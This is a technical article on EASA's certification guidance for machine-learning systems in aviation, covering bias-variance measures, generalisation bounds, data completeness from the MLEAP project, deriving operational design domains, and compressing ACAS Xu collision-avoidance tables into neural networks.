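Under LM-02, the applicant must write down, as requirements, most of the choices that developers otherwise make as they go along: the model family, the learning algorithm, the loss function and how it relates to the performance that matters, how the weights are initialized, the training hardware and software, and the expected scores on all three data sets. The applicant must also specify measures of bias, variance, robustness and stability, with an acceptable level for each.

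Under this requirement, the applicant for the taxiway camera would have to justify a loss function that treats a false alarm and a missed obstacle as equally bad. The applicant also proposes the acceptable performance levels, which generally depend on the use. EASA gives no numbers and says only that disturbances in stability tests should be representative of the ODD.

The applicant must also confirm that the system cannot learn online, meaning that its weights cannot change in service. EASA says it will not accept applications for systems that learn online at this stage. This exclusion follows from the rest of the process, because evidence about a frozen network would be of little use for judging the same network after a month of further learning. It does not rule out retraining on the ground, which Issue 02 treats as a modification of an approved model.

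LM-04 is the most ambitious objective in the list. The applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which means stating how far the error in operation could exceed the error in development, and with what probability. The classical bounds get tighter with more training data and looser with a more complex family of models. EASA admits that for large networks they are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it would let applicants derive a bound from the test results. Such a bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but it needs a large test set. Bounds are harder to establish for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and this is one reason EASA currently limits such learning to components at assurance level D or its equivalents.

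### Bias, variance and reproducible training

During training, the applicant records how the loss and the error change and how the model scores on the validation set (LM-05). LM-07 requires evidence that the training process is reproducible and that the choice of model family took account of the bias-variance trade-off.

In statistics, bias and variance describe what would happen if developers repeated the training with fresh data. Let *f*(*x*) be the right answer for picture *x*, and *h*_D(*x*) the answer of a model trained on data set D. Averaged over all the data sets that the developers might have drawn, the squared error splits into two parts:

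E[(*h*_D(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] = (E[*h*_D(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + E[(*h*_D(*x*) − E[*h*_D(*x*)])²].

The first part is the square of the bias, the distance between the average model and the truth. The second is the variance, the amount individual models scatter around that average. A family with high variance gives a noticeably different function each time, which is why EASA ties variance to reproducibility. The methods it lists for LM-07 are consistent with this meaning. In bootstrapping, for example, developers sample many new data sets with replacement from the one they have, train a model on each and compare the results.

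Under LM-08, the applicant checks whether the bias and variance of the *selected* model meet the levels set under LM-02. EASA proposes a different measure for this check. It measures bias as the mean of the "in-sample error" (the error on the training data) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. For a single selected model, this most naturally means calculating how much the model's error varies from one training picture to another. That quantity is different from the variance in the formula, and one can be high while the other is low.

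Suppose that a taxiway is always clear, but labellers mistakenly mark a random 10% of the pictures "obstacle". One classifier always answers "clear". Another finds the most similar training picture and copies its label. With "clear" as 0 and "obstacle" as 1, and no two training pictures alike, the measures come out as follows:

| Classifier | LM-08 "bias" | LM-08 "variance" | Statistical bias | Statistical variance |
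|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "clear" | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the nearest label | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The first classifier is always right and never changes with the data, but it scores worse on LM-08's measures because it disagrees with the wrong labels. The second reproduces every label it has seen, so its training error is zero, but its answer on a new picture depends on whether the nearest training picture was mislabeled.

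A more charitable reading is that applicants should train the model repeatedly, calculate the average training error each time and report how much those averages vary. But the copying classifier's average training error is always zero, so its variance is also zero. On either reading, LM-08's measure does not match the statistical meaning of variance.

The practical damage is probably limited. The measure is only an anticipated means of compliance, and an applicant could instead reuse the estimates from LM-07 for LM-08. A correctly labelled test set would also show that the copying classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Still, a company that relied on the suggested measure for LM-08 could report an excellent variance for a network that had memorised its training data.

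Resampling also has a limit, because it reuses data from the same sources. It could have missed the disagreement among D'Amour and colleagues' retinal networks if it had been run only on pictures from familiar cameras. EASA covers the source of that disagreement, random starting values, under a separate objective, LM-11. Its record-keeping rules (CM-01) cover the simpler kind of reproducibility by having applicants archive the data sets and tools needed to rebuild the model.

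### Verifying the trained network

After training, the applicant measures the network's performance on the test set (LM-09) and passes the result to the safety assessment. EASA warns that if the developers go back and change the data or the settings because of this result, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one. A new test set could be expensive, but reusing the old one gradually turns it into a second validation set.

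LM-10 introduces requirements-based verification, so the applicant needs test cases for every requirement that applies to the trained network. One requirement might be that the taxiway network detects a parked vehicle at 50 metres in 99.9% of pictures taken in light rain. Conventional verification also traces requirements to tests, but it then traces code back to requirements. That second step has no direct equivalent for weights, so the applicant has to look for unintended behaviour by other means.

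Two of those means have similar names. LM-11 covers the stability of the *learning algorithm*. Developers change the training conditions, for example by replacing some pictures, adding noise, altering labels or using other starting weights, and examine how much the trained network changes. For LM-12, which covers the stability of the *trained model*, they keep the weights fixed, disturb the inputs, for instance with sensor noise, and observe the outputs across the whole ODD, including its edges. A network can pass LM-12 and fail LM-11 if each training run produces a smooth but different function.

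LM-13 adds robustness to adverse conditions such as snow or fog, to inputs from outside the ODD, and to "adversarial" inputs, which are found by searching for cases where the network fails. EASA considers formal methods promising here, but notes that they seem limited to small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. They can also help find adversarial inputs, which developers can then add to the training data before retraining the network.

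### Implementation, and a check on the checks

Engineers next convert the network for the aircraft's computer. EASA wants them to treat changes that can alter the network's behaviour, such as removing weights, as part of training (LM-06), so the later verification covers them. For other conversions, the applicant sets tolerances in advance, confirms that the network has kept its required properties (IMP-06), and reruns the test set on the converted version (IMP-08). The rerun should reveal a picture whose score slips from 0.51 to 0.49, provided the test set contains one like it. Ordinary software standards apply to the code, though EASA says graphics processors, which often run neural networks, still need their own guidance.

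In 2020, the W-shaped diagram had a step called "independent data and learning verification". Issue 02 calls it "verification of verification" and leaves the degree of independence to a general objective on quality assurance. The applicant reassesses the ODD, confirms that the test set covers it (DM-08), and reviews the test procedures and results (LM-16). LM-16 also requires performance measurements that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This is far more practical than covering every combination of all the parameters. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give 45 pairs and 4,500 combinations to cover, instead of ten billion. But these measurements could still miss a fault that appears only when low sun, a wet surface and worn paint occur together.

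### Trials and complaints

EASA has tried the guidance on several examples, including a visual landing aid (with Daedalean), an automatic taxiing system (with Boeing), aircraft trajectory prediction and corrosion inspection planning. It describes these as partial applications, so they don't show what it would take to meet every objective at once.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through the process for a prototype collision-avoidance system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used a complete table of correct answers for training, validation and testing alike. This departs from the separate data sets of DM-06, but it makes sense when the network is meant to compress a known table rather than handle unseen inputs. It also suggests that EASA wrote the data objectives mainly with sampled data in mind. Christensen and colleagues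 also argue that the W-shaped process is not enough by itself and favour an extended version with more agile development. Issue 02 partly addresses this by treating the learning phases as highly iterative and recommending automated data pipelines, version control and checks for drift in operating data.

Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, raises the more basic objection that EASA specifies certain properties of the operational domain and the ODD but gives developers no guidance on format or methodology. As a result, ODDs for the same application can differ widely. For collision avoidance, one published ODD lists the ranges of the network's inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, while another includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. The DLR team treated the two as equivalent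 for its purposes, but a data set could cover the first completely and contain no information about the weather.

By the time Werner wrote, EASA had overseen MLEAP, a research project on methods. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final MLEAP report, the project aimed to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, with work on representative data, generalisation and robustness. Issue 02 already uses some of the project's interim findings, though these still leave much of the decision to experts.

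### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same DLR researchers, proposes a method for building the ODD from recorded data points. Experts usually write down the parameters and their ranges early in a project, but separate ranges cannot express how the parameters depend on each other. If an aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots in clear weather but only 10 in fog, separate ranges for speed and visibility would allow 30 knots in fog. The method also doesn't rely on drawing the smallest convex shape around the data, which can include conditions that don't belong.

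Each recorded condition xᵢ gets an "affinity", a bump that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bump in each direction, and the method derives it from the distances to neighbouring points. The bumps combine into

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and a condition lies inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Take recorded crosswinds of 10 and 14 knots, with bumps 2 knots wide. At 12 knots each bump contributes 0.61, which gives a combined affinity of 0.85. At 18 knots the combined affinity is only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, 12 knots is inside and 18 is outside.

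The method uses held-out recorded points to set the threshold, so that the share of valid conditions it wrongly excludes stays within a documented limit. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are outside the ODD. If the affinity at one of these is too high, the algorithm narrows the bump that contributes most there, and repeats this until every such condition is safely excluded. The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of their order, which helps a certifier repeat the calculation. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the derived domain converges to that of the true one. They validated the method on synthetic examples and one aviation case.

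DM-07 uses the ODD to judge whether the data are complete, which becomes circular if a developer derives the ODD from the training data. Those data will look nearly complete whatever they lack, because a condition that nobody recorded usually falls outside the ODD. A developer could reduce the problem by deriving the ODD from operational flight records and collecting the training data separately. Specialists would still have to choose the parameters and identify conditions that belong outside the ODD. The method also merges near-identical records and ignores how often each condition occurred when it draws the boundary, so the boundary alone cannot show whether the data are representative.

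### The 2026 draft and the binding rules

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning adds substantially to the task of verifying training, because the system generates much of its own experience as it learns and there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to check. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, the draft therefore extends the checks for completeness and representativeness to training scenarios and knowledge bases.

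The draft also renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 in two. According to Christensen and colleagues' paper on collision avoidance, S-LM-06 requires a bound *a priori*, before training, and SU-LM-14 requires one *a posteriori*, on the trained model. SU-LM-14 also absorbs the old LM-14, which required applicants to check their bounds against the test set. The split separates two claims that Issue 02 combined: that a given kind of model with a given amount of data should generalise, and that the particular trained network does.

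The draft may also make compliance harder for applicants with large networks. Under Issue 02, they could address LM-04 with a bound calculated from the test results. In the draft, such a bound seems to belong to the second objective, and Christensen and colleagues consider the available theoretical bounds too loose to satisfy the first. EASA could still change this in the final version.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, the usual first public step towards a new aviation rule. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be incorporated into aviation law. EASA says on the proposal's page that the specifications should first serve the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act and might later extend to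 others. Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes the proposal as the first of two stages, with three months for comments.

The second stage would add this general framework to the rules for each domain. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference include those on pilots, air traffic controllers, air traffic management and aerodromes. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but no second proposal.

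## Two European projects that tried to measure error on unseen data

EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, LM-04, draws on work that the agency began in 2019 with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the visual landing aid. Their first project studied generalisation in theory. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), appeared in March 2020, and EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined, among other things, whether a performance guarantee still holds after the move from the training computers to the aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the 2024 version of which adds an appendix on graphics processors.

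MLEAP, the later project, tried the available methods on actual aviation tasks. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), found that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but that the results for deep networks were inconclusive.

### The gap as a formula

Write *f* for the intended function, *f̂* for the learned function and *m* for a measure of how wrong an answer is. For the taxiway camera, *m* can be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The *in-sample error* is the average of *m* over the *N* pictures that the developers have:

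E_in = (1/N) Σ m(f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)).

The *out-of-sample error* is the average to expect in service:

E_out = E[m(f̂(x), f(x))],

where the expectation runs over all the pictures the camera could take, each weighted by how likely it is to occur. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the size of the difference, G = |E_out − E_in|.

Developers can calculate E_in but not E_out, since that would take every picture the camera will ever see, together with the right answer. A generalisation bound is therefore a statement about probability:

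P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the chance of having collected an unlucky data set, not a failure rate in flight. If δ is 0.001 and a thousand teams each collect their own data in the same way, at most about one team would be expected to have a bound that is false for its network, and that team could not tell this from its data.

EASA's definition uses the in-sample error on the training set. Developers can instead measure it on a test set, which greatly changes the amount of data they need.

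### Bounds from a test set

Suppose the network is finished and someone tests it on *n* pictures that played no part in its development. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the test error is too low by ε or more:

P(E_out − E_in ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). A margin of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence therefore requires about 34,500 pictures. If the network misclassifies 2% of them, then with 99.9% confidence its error in service is below 3%. The formula does not depend on the network, so it holds for any number of weights.

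It does require the developers to settle on the network before they see its test score. If they compare M candidates on the same pictures, the chance of a misleading score can be up to M times as large. The requirement becomes

n = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²),

which for 100 candidates is about 58,000 pictures. This is affordable because M enters only through its logarithm, but the developers have to know M and count honestly. Cima and colleagues concede that the first CoDANN report was "somewhat misleading" about keeping the test set out of model selection.

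### Bounds from the training set

Training also uses the training pictures to choose among candidates, one for each setting of the weights. Bounding the gap from the training error requires a substitute for M that stays finite.

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found one. The VC dimension *d* of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3: a line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. A family with a small *d* can produce only a limited number of different labellings of *N* pictures, and that number takes the place of M. EASA prints the resulting bound as

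G < √([d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)]/N).

For a family with a VC dimension of one million and a training set of one million pictures, the first term under the root is ln 2, the second is negligible, and the bound is about 0.83. A network that makes no errors in training could still be wrong 83% of the time on unseen pictures, which is worse than tossing a coin. EASA's version is tighter than a common textbook form, which adds 1 to the first logarithm and gives 1.30, more than the largest possible error.

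To bring the bound down to 0.01 with the same *d*, the developers would need about 1.2 × 10¹¹ training pictures, roughly 3.6 million times as many as the test-set calculation requires. A VC dimension of a million is a reasonable assumption, since for typical networks it grows at least as fast as the number of weights.

The bound is this loose because it covers every possible distribution of inputs and every function in the family, including those that memorise the training pictures. In practice, training seems to find much better functions than the worst ones available. Deep networks usually have more parameters than training examples and yet generalise very well, as Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues note in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), a report on a joint project of Daedalean and the FAA. A huge VC bound therefore gives a regulator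 nothing to rely on, but it is no evidence that a network is bad.

### Counting bits instead of weights

Engineers can often shrink a trained network drastically without losing much accuracy, which suggests that a million weights may carry far less than a million weights' worth of information. Compression bounds exploit this. At most 2ᵇ different networks fit into *b* bits under a code fixed before training, so 2ᵇ can stand in for M:

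E_out − E_in < √([b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2N)).

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to describe. With a million training pictures and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the engineers can compress the network to 10,000 bits, the bound falls to 0.059. For a gap of 0.01, they would have to describe the network in about 280 bits, or 35 bytes, and a network that small would probably make many more errors in training. The developer wants the smallest sum of training error and gap, and beyond some point further compression increases that sum.

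The guarantee also applies to the compressed network rather than the original. This drawback matters less in aviation, because engineers may have to compress the network anyway to fit it on the aircraft's computer.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the idea. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the developers fix a probability distribution P over possible weights. Training then yields a second distribution, Q, concentrated on weights that fit the data. One standard form of the bound is

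E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)]/(2N)),

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If training barely has to move, the bound is tight whatever the number of weights. With a million pictures, δ = 0.001 and a divergence of 5,000, the gap is at most 0.05. If Q puts all its weight on one network that P made exactly as likely as a *b*-bit code would, the divergence is *b* ln 2, and the compression bound comes back almost unchanged. In other cases the guarantee covers a randomised network that draws its weights from Q, which is an awkward thing to certify.

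Early bounds were still far from measured performance. In an example Balduzzi and colleagues give from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the bound guaranteed an accuracy of only about 5% for a network that scored 65% on the validation set. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved considerably on such results. They restricted the network's weights to a linear subspace, so that far fewer numbers describe the network, and then rounded those numbers. Their bounds were the best of the time on a variety of tasks, including tasks for which developers adapt an existing network. Lotfi and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why deep learning works, and a bound tight enough for that can still be too loose for an aircraft. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still judged the available bounds too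 loose for that use.

Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of bound. A large test set provides the numerical bound on error, and bounds based on complexity help to detect a network that is overfitting or needlessly complicated. They compare the two to verifying ordinary software by running it (dynamic verification) and by analysing its code (static verification).

### Rare failures

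An error margin of one percentage point is fine for comparing classifiers, but the failure rates allowed for aircraft are far smaller. The illustrative hazard table by Durand and colleagues allows a hazardous failure, such as a wrong latitude, at most once in ten million approaches. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical at this scale because a margin of 10⁻⁷ at 99% confidence would take 2.3 × 10¹⁴ trials.

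Fewer trials are needed if none of them fail. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln(100), or about 4.6, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ takes about 46 million independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 66 million. If an approach with the runway in view lasts a minute, 46 million of them take about 88 years of continuous flying.

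The test labels would also have to be nearly perfect. Balduzzi and colleagues include labelling and sensor errors in their mathematical description of the data and require only that these errors be small and average zero. But if annotators mislabel one picture in a thousand, a flawless network will appear to fail 46,000 times in 46 million trials, and someone will have to check each case.

Engineers can lower the requirement on the network by having other parts of the system do some of the work. Daedalean's landing system passes the network's estimates through a Kalman filter, which combines estimates from many successive pictures with a model of how the aircraft moves, so one wrong estimate need not produce a bad approach. Suppose a failure requires wrong estimates from ten pictures in a row, and the network is wrong on 1% of pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given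 run of ten is all wrong is 10⁻²⁰, but if a single cause, such as glare on the lens, spoils all ten together, the chance is still 1%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that both patterns are plausible, because the difficulty of a scene persists from picture to picture, whereas an error caused by a local quirk of the network may vanish in the next one.

### Test inputs and operational inputs

Every bound above assumes that the developers drew their data independently and from the same distribution as the inputs in service. A bound on the pneumonia detector's error, calculated from X-rays at NIH and Mount Sinai, could have been correct for those sites and still not have applied in Indiana.

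The assumption also gets harder to satisfy as the target gets stricter. Suppose that 1% of landings are in snow and the test set contains none. The error in service can then exceed the test error by almost one percentage point, even if the test set is infinite. For a target of one failure in a hundred, this may be tolerable with some margin. For a target of 10⁻⁷, the conditions missing from the test set would together have to make up less than about one operation in ten million, unless the developers have some other reason to believe the network handles them.

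Cima and colleagues therefore treat a check on the input distribution as "an essential prerequisite" for any guarantee on unseen data. In service, a monitor performs this check by flagging unfamiliar inputs. It can keep the system from relying on the network where the guarantee no longer applies, but it cannot make up for an unrepresentative test set.

### A million pictures of runways

Balduzzi and colleagues worked out a test-set bound for the landing system. The system's network takes a picture of a runway and estimates six quantities, such as the position of the point where the runway's edges would meet on the horizon. It also estimates the uncertainty of each. Dividing an error by the predicted uncertainty gives a normalised error, which should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 if the network is well calibrated.

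The normalised errors looked roughly like a bell curve, so the researchers could use a formula for normally distributed errors in place of Hoeffding's:

|E_out − E_in| ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n.

Here σ is the standard deviation, which they cautiously assumed to be below 5, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. They used one million pictures for *n* and set δ so that twelve statements, on the mean and spread of all six quantities, would all hold at once with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁷. The observed mean for the horizontal position of the meeting point was 0.284, with a guaranteed range of 0.255 to 0.313. This narrow range shows a small but consistent bias in the network.

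Balduzzi and colleagues did not have a million test pictures, so they measured the errors on their validation set and "optimistically" assumed that a million test pictures would have given the same values. They estimate that collecting a million pictures, at six a second, would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. This is feasible for a company that builds avionics.

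A bigger worry is that the bound treats the pictures as independent, although pictures taken a sixth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If approaches last a minute each, 46 hours contain fewer than 2,800 of them. In the worst case, where the errors within an approach are fully correlated, the effective sample size is the number of approaches, and the margin on the mean grows from 0.029 to about 0.55. The true margin is presumably between the two. For their analysis of the filter, Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how long errors stay correlated, but the bound does not account for this correlation.

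They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there had a clear bias, most likely from a lack of training data. They disclose this, and the calculation was meant to illustrate a method. But a bound on error on unseen data should cover runways where the network does badly, and a real applicant who left one out would also have to remove it from the ODD.

The data had other gaps. Dividing each of three position parameters into ten intervals gives 1,000 boxes, and about 700 of them contained at least one picture. Many of the empty ones correspond to approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far off the centreline. The pictures also included no desert backgrounds and no runways wider than 50 metres. Synthetic pictures could fill some of the empty boxes, but the developers would then have to show that the network responds to simulated runways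 as it does to real ones.

According to EASA's account of the same system, Daedalean took the good precaution of considering runways and landings when it divided its data, so that the validation and test sets would include some runways that were not in the training set.

### MLEAP's three applications

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP between 2022 and 2024. EASA had asked them for methods that could support guarantees on the completeness and representativeness of data, the generalisation of models, and the robustness of algorithms and models. The consortium made each of these three topics a separate task, and generally tried a method on small "toy" problems before trying it on three aviation applications.

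In the first application, a network transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with background noise, varying speeds and several accents, including French and Chinese. The target word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 10%. The second application looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose network has to reproduce a set of lookup tables completely.

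The first two targets are averages, which give a safety engineer little information about how serious the errors are or how they are distributed. A ten-word instruction with one wrong word exactly meets a 10% word error rate, whether the wrong word is "please" or the altitude. The MLEAP Consortium itself asks what 95% accuracy means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. If the inspection network misses 5% of dents at random, a second inspection may catch most of them, but if it misses every dent near a row of rivets, a second inspection with the same network will miss them again. Both cases satisfy the same bound on the average error.

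### Measuring whether data are complete

The data task mattered most for the bounds because their central assumption is about the data. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative the data are. Some come from the technical requirements, such as the number of input dimensions and the intended level of autonomy. Others come from the development process, such as labelling, or from other qualities of the data, such as the balance between classes and how current the records are. The researchers organized contributions from more than 80 references around these factors and selected methods to try.

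Almost none of the tools were designed for this purpose. One group of methods uses entropy, a measure of how much information a sample contains. A picture of a crowded apron has much more entropy than a picture of clear sky. A region of the data with high entropy and few samples probably needs more samples. Another group compares samples between two data sets, for instance to check whether the test set resembles the training set. A third traces combinations of features through a tree to find branches with few examples. The consortium also tried commercial tools.

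Ideally, a method would isolate the factors one at a time, but none of the methods isolated even a subset of them. If a data set of dents gets a poor score, the developer cannot tell from the score whether the photographers missed part of the fuselage, the labellers overlooked small dents, or one type of damage far outnumbers the rest. Each fault needs a different remedy. The consortium calls the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and says that experts must analyse it rigorously. It still found the methods useful for organising an assessment and dismissed few of them outright.

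Results also depended on the type of data. The methods gave usable results on tables and images but nothing helpful on numerical representations of speech. The consortium considers classification systems reasonably well covered and transcription systems much less so.

Better tools alone may not solve this because, as the consortium points out, an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data are meant to represent. Every generalisation bound takes that distribution for granted. In practice, experts have to supply it through the ODD, and a bound's confidence level does not account for the chance that they are wrong.

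### Trying the bounds on real networks

The consortium first applied several generalisation bounds to very small models with small data sets. The bounds behaved differently depending on the model's architecture, so a conclusion from one method did not carry over to the others. The same was true in the aviation applications. Some bounds were precise enough on moderately sized networks to support confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but the bounds were inconclusive on deep networks.

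Part of the trouble may be what the bounds measure. Several use a norm, a number that summarises how large the network's weights are, on the theory that small weights make a simpler function and so a smaller gap. In its review of existing work, the consortium found that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, and it lists this among the pitfalls for developers. A developer using such a measure to choose between two networks could systematically pick the worse one.

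A norm can be misleading. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, one can multiply all the weights into a layer, and any constants added in that layer, by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten. The network still computes the same function and makes the same errors, but the sum of its squared weights can be many times larger.

The consortium therefore recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the system gives a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. The developers take, say, 999 labelled examples that the network has not seen and score how badly it does on each. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores no worse than the 950th-lowest of these scores. For new inputs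 from the same source as the examples, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, however large the network is. This is an average over all inputs, so the sets can miss the right answer much more often at dusk and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee again depends on the new inputs resembling the old ones.

Robustness and stability were easier to examine, though formal proofs were still mostly limited to the neighbourhood of particular inputs, as EASA had noted. The consortium rates statistical methods as suitable for assessing the stability of the training algorithm itself, and formal methods as unsuitable because the algorithm is probably too large to analyse. The standards bodies ISO and IEC use "robustness" for behaviour under both ordinary and adverse inputs, while EASA calls behaviour under ordinary inputs "stability", so an applicant who follows both ISO/IEC and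 EASA has to translate between their terms.

The consortium arranged its recommendations into a development process with evaluations before and after training. Before training, developers use data quality and generalisation bounds to work out how much data they need. After training, they check the bounds along with technical measures and indicators that matter to the operator. EASA's 2026 draft similarly splits LM-04 in two. Neither document specifies which method an applicant should use, and Werner wrote in 2026 that there were still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

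The MLEAP consortium tried two ways of correcting for imbalance in the ACAS Xu data, and neither clearly improved generalisation. This matters less for ACAS Xu than for MLEAP's other applications, because its lookup tables already contain the right answers. Developers can check a network against every entry instead of estimating its error from a sample.

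## Collision-avoidance networks checked against a complete specification

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to succeed it. ACAS Xa advises the crews of large aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu can direct drones to turn. The networks in the earlier examples learned from pictures or speech because nobody could write down the right answer for every input. For ACAS X, engineers have computed the right answer for millions of encounters and stored the results in tables, and they turned to neural networks only because the tables were too big to store on the aircraft.

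### Where the tables come from

Designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. At each step the two aircraft are in some state *s*, the system issues an advisory *a*, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*. A reward function R penalises near midair collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also penalises unnecessary alerts and changes of direction. The score Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from issuing advisory *a* now and choosing well afterwards. A computer starts with every score at zero and repeats the update

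Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. T is the probability of moving to *s′*, the sum runs over all next states, the maximum is over the next advisories *a′*, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. The best advisory in a state is the one with the highest score.

In ACAS Xu's horizontal logic, a state consists of seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020) describes the algorithm, so the intended function is part of a published standard.

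The table is still only as good as the model it is based on. In a simplified version of the system, for example, the modelled intruder turns at its average rate half the time and at each of the two extreme rates a quarter of the time. Real intruders may not behave like this, and comparing a network with the table would not reveal the mistake.

### Squeezing a table into a network

The full horizontal table was hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that engineers cut the number of states by a factor of 180, mostly where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still needed over 2 GB. A version under 120 MB would fit on existing certified avionics, avoiding the slow and expensive process of certifying new hardware.

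The researchers trained a network to reproduce all five scores because the aircraft needs more than the best advisory. The aircraft's sensors are imprecise, so ACAS Xu weights the scores for several possible states by their likelihood and picks the advisory with the best total. It can combine scores in a similar way when there are several intruders.

A network trained with the usual squared-error loss reproduced the table's scores accurately but matched its turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased agreement on turns to 90–94%. The resulting 2.4 MB network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of all states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB,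 the best alternative they found, differed in more than 6%.

This network was 50 times slower than the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that began and ended abruptly, which a continuous function could not reproduce. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output instead. They also trained the networks to preserve the advisories that result when the system adjusts its scores in flight. The final networks had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counted equally, this difference could well be due to chance.

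These simulations show that matching the table is not the same as being safe. The table itself permits some near collisions, and a network can occasionally depart from it without causing more. Julian and colleagues even found encounters in which the network avoided a near collision that the table failed to prevent.

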